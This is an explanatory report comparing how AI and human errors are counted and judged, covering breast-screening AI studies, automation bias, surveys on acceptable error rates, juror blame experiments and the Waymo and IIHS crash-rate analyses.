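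Researchers can test whether people would act on an AI's flag by asking them before anyone knows the outcome. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a British study that did this. Two radiologists or other trained readers read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers looked at the regions it had marked and made a new decision. Their instructions were to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones. A flag led to a catch only if the senior readers recalled the woman and further tests found a cancer.

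### Cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists saw

The Norwegian reviewers knew about the cancers and could see the AI's marks. In Subelack and colleagues' mixed review, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. They judged 37 of the 119 interval cancers (31.1%) to be potentially missed.

The AI system, ProFound AI, gave scores of 50 or more to 19 of these 37 (51.4%) and to 11 of the other 82 (13.4%). At a threshold of 25, the figures were 73.0% and 34.1%, and at 75 they were 29.7% and 6.1%. The AI therefore tended to give higher scores to the images that the radiologists, working independently of it, found suspicious.

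Subelack and colleagues also conclude that the AI can identify some cancers that people cannot see, because it gave high scores to those 11. MDedge's *Artificial Intelligence Shows Promise in Detecting Missed Interval Breast Cancer* goes further and says the AI detected "a substantial number" that manual review had overlooked. But according to the study's abstract, 13.4% of women without breast cancer also score 50 or more. At that rate, 82 women without cancer would get about 11 such scores, the same number the AI gave here. So at this threshold there is no evidence that the AI detected anything in the images the radiologists considered normal. Subelack and colleagues could not check whether its marks were on the tumours, because they did not have the diagnostic mammograms.

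The 51.4% is almost four times the rate in women without cancer, so the AI was clearly responding to something in the potentially missed group. It is less clear how much a high score would have helped. The study's breakdown by threshold implies that 14 of the 19 women with high scores had already been discussed at a consensus meeting during the original screening. Radiologists had noticed something, and either they or later tests ruled out cancer. Of the 37 cases, the AI would have drawn attention to only five that had not reached a meeting. An AI flag might have changed the decision in some of the other 14, but a retrospective study cannot show that.

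### How a flag can turn into blame

An AI flag on an old scan can make a radiologist's miss look worse than it was. Suppose a screening programme had used the model in Gjesvik's study with the top-1% threshold, and its radiologists had dismissed all 922 flags on women's first mammograms. In 849 of those cases, the woman would have stayed free of cancer throughout the study, and nobody would review the decision. In the other 73, a reviewer would find a warning in the file and a cancer a few years later.

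Each of those 73 files would seem to show a radiologist ignoring a correct warning. A fair reviewer would need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms, and whether the AI's mark was on the cancer. Koch and colleagues note that dismissing high AI scores may have legal consequences, and researchers have tested how mock jurors react to AI flags.

The same problem can arise when radiologists judge an AI's misses. Woo and colleagues ran Lunit's software on mammograms from women with 1,097 breast cancers, and it failed to mark the right place for 154 of them (14%). AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that three radiologists sorted the cancers by whether they called for action, without knowing which ones the AI had missed. This kept them from judging the AI's misses more harshly or leniently than its successes. They considered 61.7% of the missed cancers detectable, according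 to ecancer. But every woman in the study had cancer, so that figure does not show how many healthy women the radiologists would have recalled by the same standard.

### Reading a scan after seeing someone else's verdict

Reviewers who can see an AI's marks may look harder at the marked places. In the Norwegian review of the 61 cancers, the radiologists saw at least a non-specific finding at about half of the sites each model had correctly marked four years before diagnosis (13 of 26 and 12 of 27). They saw nothing at any of the sites the model had not marked (17 for model A and 20 for model B). The models may have marked the sites where there was something to see, or the marks may have led the radiologists to see something. Having the radiologists grade each site before seeing the marks would have helped to separate these explanations.

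The companion study of 120 mammograms from women without cancer hints at how much the marks matter. The original readers had scored them all 1, or normal. A score of 2 or higher would have sent a case to a consensus meeting. When two radiologists reread the mammograms with the AI marks, they gave scores that high to 25 of the 60 they read without earlier mammograms for comparison (42%) and to 4 of the 60 they read with earlier ones (7%). They did so even though they knew that none of the women had cancer, which should have lowered their scores.

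Martiniussen and colleagues relate the higher scores to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The marks probably explain only a small part of the 42%, since the rate was much lower when earlier mammograms were available. Every mammogram in the sample had started with the lowest possible score, so a second reading could only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

Better evidence on whether one reader's decision influences the next comes from ordinary screening with two human readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. The computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second in about a third of cases. Second readers recalled 4.73% of women when they could not see the first reader's decision and 5.18% when they could.

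Some of this gap must have another cause, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to see. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways, such as having more experienced readers. If the first readers' gap of 0.26 percentage points reflects such differences, blinding can account for only 0.19 of the second readers' 0.45 points.

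The influence is clearer when the first reader wanted a recall. For women at their first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. When the first reader had passed the mammogram as normal, second readers recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision. In England, disagreements go to arbitration, so a second reader who copies a recall removes a check that might have spared the woman further tests.

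A visible all-clear may have more influence in other settings. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83.1% of cancers when second readers were blinded to the first reading and 75.5% when they were not. The recall rates were 3.3% and 2.9%, respectively. Every woman whom either reader flagged was recalled, so copying a first reader's recall did not affect the recall rate. The lower rate without blinding therefore suggests that some second readers accepted an all-clear they would otherwise have questioned. A reviewer who sees that both an AI and a radiologist passed an old scan may do the same.

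In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four French radiologists act as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI system for a random half of the cases and another radiologist for the rest. All marks appeared as identical boxes. In a separate random half of the cases, the second reader was told whether the marks came from the AI or a person.

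The second readers rejected the AI's false alarms on benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits) in 29 of 46 cases (63%), on benign microcalcifications in 81 of 177 (46%) and on benign masses in only 9 of 42 (21%). A large calcium deposit is usually easy to recognise as harmless, whereas a mass is harder to dismiss once it has been marked. An AI that makes obvious mistakes may therefore do less harm when second readers check its marks than one that makes the same number of plausible mistakes.

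After adjustment for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists scrutinise AI more closely, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Randomising whether second readers knew who the first reader was gives better evidence of closer scrutiny. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not.

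The second readers also rejected 13 correct AI marks on cancers but no correct marks by radiologists. In six of the 13 cases, they did not know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of AI cannot be the whole explanation. The rates may differ in ordinary screening, because nearly 40% of the women in the experiment had cancer and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, consensus panels recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Further tests found cancer in 3.4% of the women recalled from the first group and 22% of those recalled from the second. For every 1,000 women flagged, that is about five cancers from 142 recalls for a single radiologist and about ten from 46 for the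 AI. The panels may have picked out the few AI flags that mattered, or they may have dismissed many other cancers, and only later follow-up can show which. Researchers who credit AI with every correct mark in a retrospective study are assuming that panels like these would have acted on all of them.

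## Whether people judge AI errors more harshly than human errors

People often say they forgive a human mistake more easily than the same mistake by a machine. If reviewers do this, they will record more errors for an AI than for a radiologist who performs equally well. The claim could mean that people demand a lower error rate from AI in advance, lose more trust when they see it fail, or blame it more for the harm. People who are strict on one of these points can be lenient on another.

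### What error rate people accept in advance

On the first day a Copenhagen hospital used an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, a local expert judged that the system had got its first patient wrong. The team that had introduced the system became more sceptical of it than they had expected. At a morning conference, they then asked the department's staff, including secretaries and administrators, how often it was acceptable for human readers to make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often it was acceptable for AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

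In an earlier test, the AI had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had error rates of 10–14% when researchers compared them with experts. Neither the AI nor the human readers would have met the standard the staff set for AI.

The gap between 11.3% and 6.8% is less certain than it looks. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded as an outlier one person who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, raise the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.07. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, so they had a human figure in mind when they chose one for AI.

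In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy living. They randomly assigned each person to questions about computer programs or human experts. For example, they asked how many errors would be acceptable if a program assessed 100 offenders who were at risk of reoffending and classed some of them as safe. People expected algorithms to be wrong about 20–30% of the time but would accept an error rate of only 5–7%, and their answers about experts were not consistently different. Those over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms than from humans.

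The Danish and German results may differ because of the topics or the participants, or because people apply a double standard only when they compare AI and humans directly. The German answers suggest that an "acceptable" error rate is partly a wish, because people named rates far below those they believed human experts achieve.

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The questionnaires described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain and refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95 of the 100, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50.

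In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it can call everyone sick. The respondents wanted both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, which is much harder to achieve.

This is not necessarily a double standard, because the comparison was with how well a nurse does rather than how well a nurse should do. People who learn that a nurse misses 16 emergencies in 100 may want any replacement, human or not, to miss fewer. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the answers may not represent either group well.

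Specialists show clearer signs of a double standard. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology* found that 64.1% of respondents thought an AI for disease screening would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so of an AI that supports diagnosis. Roughly half of practising specialists would not meet that standard. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that some Australian dermatologists were even stricter, with 30.3% wanting the AI's error rate to match that of the best dermatologist. A hospital may still have good reason to be stricter with a product it can decline to buy, particularly since a fault in one system can affect every patient whose scan it reads.

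Patients may care less about whether a human or an AI makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, people with the condition ranked different ways of deciding on treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than who decided.

### How people react after seeing an error

The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who described "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Stachowicz and Idzikowska's summary in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* is that people who saw an algorithm make even one error often lost trust in it and abandoned it faster than they abandoned a person who had made a comparable error. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more.

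Those experiments are older than today's AI systems, and not all later results agree with them. Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people, mostly young adults, to imagine getting advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert on a plane ticket, a winter jacket and an investment. The decision always turned out badly, because the person had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Overall, participants were more willing to consult the human again. But after following wrong advice, they were not significantly less willing to return to the AI than to the expert. They seem to have preferred human advisers in general, without holding wrong advice against the AI more than against the expert.

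How people react to an error can also depend on what the system is called. In an experiment in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, participants saw a system make a mistake in the seventh round of a task about stocks or cryptocurrencies. Their trust ratings afterwards averaged 67.1 for a system presented as AI and 62.7 for one presented as an algorithm. The difference remained after adjusting for trust before the mistake. Findings about "algorithms" from 2015 may therefore overstate how harshly people react to "AI" now.

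How much trust people lose in an automated aid after it makes a mistake depends partly on the outcome. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people choose which of two pictures they had seen before, look at an aid's recommendation, and then make a final choice. The participants then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid. Each person did this 40 times. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong than when it was right, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

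This resembles outcome bias, but the participants determined the outcome themselves by following or ignoring the aid, so the trials that ended badly may have differed in other ways, such as being harder. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether participants would have lost less trust in a person.

### Whom jurors blame when a radiologist uses AI

When a patient sues, the doctor who used the AI may be held responsible for the harm. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. The participants acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied the information about AI in the case, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with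 the patient in each version.

| What the jurors read about AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The false discovery rate is the share of an AI's flags that are false alarms, and the false omission rate is the share of its all-clears that are misses.

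When the radiologist missed the brain bleed, 72.9% of jurors found the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had also missed it. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But jurors knew the warning was correct, which the radiologist didn't know when deciding.

Jurors who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms found the radiologist liable only 48.8% of the time. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. The share of flags that are false alarms can be much higher than half, and was 92% in Gjesvik's study of old mammograms.

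Error rates can also make jurors too lenient. With a false discovery rate of 50%, half of the flags are correct, which is a strong reason to check a brain scan carefully before giving a patient a drug that can worsen bleeding.

The false omission rate is even easier to misread, because it depends on how rare the condition is. If one patient in 100 has a brain bleed, an AI that never flags anyone has a false omission rate of 1%. When jurors were told of this same rate, the share siding with the patient fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. They may have inferred that the AI catches nearly all bleeds and that the patient's must therefore have been hard to see, but neither follows from a 1% rate.

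Both disclosures had smaller effects in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two conditions, or the severity of their outcomes, differently.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up from 2026, describes how 282 people each judged one of two versions of the case of the missed brain bleed. The AI's flag, the radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, but the radiologist's routine differed. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

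According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the jurors' instructions defined the duty of care by what radiologists ordinarily do. Jurors may have seen a second reading as a sign of extra care, or the first reading as evidence that the bleed was hard to see without help. The experiment did not test either explanation or show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

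Baird worries that such verdicts give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he points out that patients then suffer anxiety and undergo further tests.

The jurors in both experiments judged the radiologist, not the AI. Their verdicts show that an AI's correct flag can make a human error look worse, but they don't show whether people judge an AI's error more harshly than a human's. Every version also ended in harm, so the experiments can't show how much knowing the outcome affected the verdicts.

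### Blame for the machine itself

Research on self-driving cars offers a closer comparison, because the machine takes the driver's place. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 American trial judges to assess an accident involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. Judges deciding fault assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver, and those deciding damages awarded more compensation for the same injury when the car was self-driving. Hostility towards car companies cannot explain the higher awards, because the defendant was the same in both versions.

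Members of the public may react similarly, but not to every accident. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust in road traffic accidents* reports that people blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a human driver in five of six simulated accidents, although the events and consequences were identical. In the sixth, they blamed the human driver much more. A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to the incident being more foreseeable for the human. Hindsight bias makes events look more foreseeable, so it could increase blame for people and machines by different amounts, depending on what reviewers think each can foresee.

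When a person and a machine share control, people tend to blame the person. *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2019) reports that an international team including Edmond Awad found this for crashes in which both had made mistakes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, this held whether the human was the primary or the secondary driver. People can also blame the occupants of a fully driverless car. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people did not think these occupants had more control over the driving, but did expect them to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

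Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility for harm from an AI system. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear it, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Some experiments have found leniency towards AI. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) compared moral judgments of humans and AIs in the same scenarios. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy, and often explained that an AI only does what its programming makes it do. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine. Companies might benefit similarly. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem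 human* describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more and the company less.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because moral blame and legal liability are different. A person can consistently believe both that software cannot be guilty and that its manufacturer should pay for the damage.

When people work with several AI systems, they may also blame the wrong one for a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had a small sample of 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. After a bad result, players tended to blame one of the advisers and to change decisions that had little to do with the failure.

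### The missing experiment

There appears to be no direct test, which would vary both whether reviewers know the outcome and whether a human or an AI made the decision.

In the closest study, *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Then either a dry season left the pollution concentrated and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody did. Each participant read one of the 12 versions.

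When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot had known about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = 0.047), the reverse of ordinary outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer had not predicted this reversal, and it needs replication because the study used a single story and only about 43 people per version. They suggest that people may look for a responsible human once somebody has been harmed. Ratings of how wrong the action was depended mainly on whether the agent knew about the pollution, and hardly at all on whether it was a robot, an employee or a company.

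The experiment tests outcome bias rather than hindsight bias. Whether anyone fell ill depended on the weather. Every participant learned an outcome, and the story included what Jarvis knew, so nobody had to judge what Jarvis could have foreseen.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy also varied the outcome in an experiment, but they compared car warning systems with and without AI rather than an AI with a person. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, AI assistants received more credit than blame. This is another sign that a bad outcome does not always count more heavily against a machine.

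The missing experiment could use an old scan that a reader had passed as normal. All reviewers would see the same scan and all-clear, but half would believe that the all-clear came from a radiologist and half that it came from an AI. Within each half, some would learn that the patient later had cancer, some that the patient stayed well, and some would learn nothing about the outcome. They would estimate how likely the scan was to show a cancer and how many competent readers would have reported it, and then decide whether the all-clear was an error.

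Suppose a radiologist or an AI gives the all-clear to a patient who turns out to have cancer, and reviewers who don't know the outcome call this an error 10% of the time for the radiologist and 20% for the AI. If the figures are 30% and 40% among reviewers who know about the cancer, reviewers are harsher towards the AI in general, but knowing the outcome raises both figures by the same amount. If the AI's figure is 60% instead, knowing the outcome raises it more than the radiologist's. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations if every reviewer in their study knows about the cancer.

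Each reviewer should judge only a human or only an AI, to avoid the direct comparison that may have widened the gap in Copenhagen. The descriptions should also give both readers the same error rates and information about the patient. Otherwise reviewers might judge the AI more harshly because they assume it is more accurate, or more leniently because they assume it never saw the patient's notes. To measure outcome bias separately, the researchers could state the exact risk of cancer in every version, as Baron and Hershey did with the risk of surgery.

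Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose that knowing about the cancer lowers reviewers' ratings of a radiologist by 0.8 standard deviations and their ratings of an AI by 1.1. About 25 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect on ratings of the radiologist, but the same chance of detecting the difference between the two effects would require about 350 in each of four groups. The radiology experiments on hindsight and expectation had between 12 and 34 radiologists. Fewer reviewers would be needed if each judged many scans, and this may be the only practical way to test the people who would review AI errors in a hospital.

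## Counting human errors the same way

Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each pass the same 231 mammograms as normal, and all the women turn out to have cancer. The hospital gives the AI's cases to reviewers who can see where each tumour grew, and the radiologist's cases to reviewers who don't know which women had cancer. If the results match those of Hofvind and colleagues, who compared these two kinds of review, the first group will count 83 misses and the second 46. The AI will appear to have missed 1.8 times as many cancers, although both made the same decisions.

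Real differences between readers are often much smaller than that. In the Swedish MASAI trial, women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than women in the other group. An unequal review could easily hide or reverse a difference of that size.

Dividing the AI's count by 1.8 would not solve the problem, because the factor changes from one review to the next. It was 1.75 in Ciatto's experiment and less than 0.5 in Moshina's. To find the right factor, the hospital would have to review some cases both ways, and it might as well review both readers the same way.

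### The crashes that drivers don't report

Driverless cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until a 2025 amendment, they had to report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

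In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, tried to compare human and automated drivers on an equal footing. They took the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates. They also removed about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%).

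The researchers discarded about 25% of crashes, then removed 78% of the rest because they judged that nobody would have reported them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) gives the impression that the 25% covered both steps.

Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles in this period, so it is the only one whose crash rate can be calculated. TechSpot reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

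This result would have reversed if every crash that Waymo logged had been compared with the crashes that people reported to the police. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes were reportable, as in the whole set, the 64 reportable crashes came from about 296 logged crashes. The true number may be higher, since *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 455 driverless Waymo crashes in the same federal files for the same years.

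| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those a person would probably have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All logged crashes, if 22% were reportable | about 296 | 5.9 | 46% higher |
| All logged crashes, by Jang's count | 455 | 9.1 | 124% higher |

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study needs far more data, citing the 24 million crashes US police recorded in those four years. But the study already had 222 billion miles of human driving, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. Allowing for chance variation in a count of that size, Waymo's true crash rate would be about 60% to 76% lower than the human rate. More data would most improve the estimates for individual cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in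 Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Guessing what a driver would have done

The coders at IIHS had much the same task as a hospital's review panel. They knew how each crash had ended and had to imagine what somebody would have done at the time. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had opened, whatever else had happened, but not if a person had complained of pain and then left the scene. Other coders might have chosen different criteria.

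The coders would have had to draw the line for reportable crashes very differently to erase Waymo's advantage. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the coders would have had to overlook two out of every three. Jang had a language model apply written rules to a similar set of crashes, and it classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count of reportable driverless crashes rose in proportion, its advantage would fall from 68% to 61%.

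Counting only the crashes with police involvement gives a similar figure. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS had coded as not reportable, or about 92. They were not involved in at least 32% of the 159 coded as reportable, or about 51. The total would therefore rise from 159 to at most 200, and Waymo's advantage would be about 60%, again assuming proportional change.

The comparison may also be biased against Waymo. The coders asked what a reasonable person would have reported, but the human figures are based on what real drivers reported. If real drivers report less often than the coders assumed, the human rate is too low for a fair comparison.

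The companies write the descriptions themselves, which is a more awkward problem. Jang looked at crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. In 46% of them, the description didn't mention the police and the language model classed it as not reportable. The same happened with 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had opened. The model's answers also reflected the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only how the vehicles had made contact. When Jang changed only the company's name, the model's verdict on whether a crash was reportable changed in 14% of tests.

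Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because the number of crash reports to read keeps growing. A language model would remove that obstacle, but it can't supply facts that the company left out.

### Waymo's estimate of unreported crashes

Waymo's regularly updated *Safety Impact* covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

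The human rate is partly an estimate. Waymo starts from police records and raises the number on the assumption that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, a national figure from NHTSA. If the company does this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, the recorded rate was about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage without the correction would be smaller, but still 74%.

Waymo acknowledges that the margin of error for the 32% figure is hard to calculate, because it combines police records, insurance data and a telephone survey, and that drivers in its cities may report more or fewer crashes than the national average. The figures for crashes that only damage property are even less reliable, with Waymo giving the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Adjusting for these shares would multiply the recorded human crashes by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively, which is a good reason not to base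 a comparison on minor crashes.

Crashes in which an airbag opened can be compared without this correction. Waymo had 0.29 per million miles and human drivers had 1.61, again a reduction of 82%. Some of the human crashes presumably went unreported, so the real difference may be larger.

Insurance claims provide another check, because the owner of a damaged car has as much reason to claim against Waymo as against another driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population.

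The result also depends on where people drive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* notes that downtown San Francisco has far more crashes per mile than the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. By its figures, its cars have their biggest advantage over human drivers in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes there, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two sets of figures give opposite impressions of where the cars do best, but they cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

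Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. That is the right baseline for deciding whether the cars make the roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in some of its safety research. It can't readily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Even accurate counts can mislead when the two rates count different things. In 2022, vehicles in the US traveled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make Waymo look 1.8 times as bad relative to human drivers as it should.

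### When the same rule measures different things

Applying the same definition to human and automated drivers does not always make the comparison fair. Jang tried counting only crashes with a clear injury, a deployed airbag or a tow, which are objective signs of severity. But companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal files, only the automated vehicle was towed after 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed after 159. When Jang counted every tow, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. None of those reversing crashes qualified as serious when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

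Comparing injury rates has a similar problem, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Fewer people are hurt when a car is empty, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving.

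### Hiding who made the first reading

Researchers can avoid many of these corrections by treating the AI and the people identically from the start. A 2023 trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles did this using 3,495 ultrasound scans of the heart. Each scan was used to measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. An AI system made the first measurement for a random half of the scans, and one of 25 sonographers, the specialists who perform these scans, made it for the rest. Ten cardiologists then checked and corrected the measurements without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had made them.

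The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's scans and 27.2% of the sonographers'. They could have judged the AI more harshly for being an AI only if they recognised its work, so the researchers asked them to guess who had made each first measurement. They guessed correctly for 32% of the scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. When they guessed, they were right 57% of the time, so the blinding was good but not perfect. Blinding also meant showing the AI's work on only one heartbeat per recording, so that it would look like a sonographer's, even though the AI could have measured every heartbeat.

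Even with blinding, the first measurement influenced the cardiologists, whether it came from the AI or a sonographer. The researchers therefore also compared the final results with those cardiologists had reported for the same scans in 2019. The two results differed by more than five points in 50.1% of the AI group and 54.5% of the sonographer group. The AI group still had fewer of these differences, but by about 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.4. The trial measured agreement between readers, so it could not show whether the patients would have been better off.

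### Errors that nobody can see

An AI that assists people also prevents some human errors, and reviews rarely count those. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with invented figures for radiologists. Among 10,000 patients, the AI leads the radiologists to catch 250 cancers they would otherwise have missed and to miss 100 they would otherwise have caught. A missed cancer usually prompts an investigation, so they assume that reviews reveal the AI's part in 80% of the extra misses. Hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so they assume that reviews reveal its part in only 1% of the extra catches. A hospital would then know of 80 cancers missed because of the AI and two or three caught because of it, and might abandon the system even though it increased the number of cancers caught by 150.

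Lehner and Yeo point out that hindsight bias may lead experts reviewing an AI's error to wrongly believe that they would not have made it themselves. The AI then appears to have caused an error that a person would also have made.

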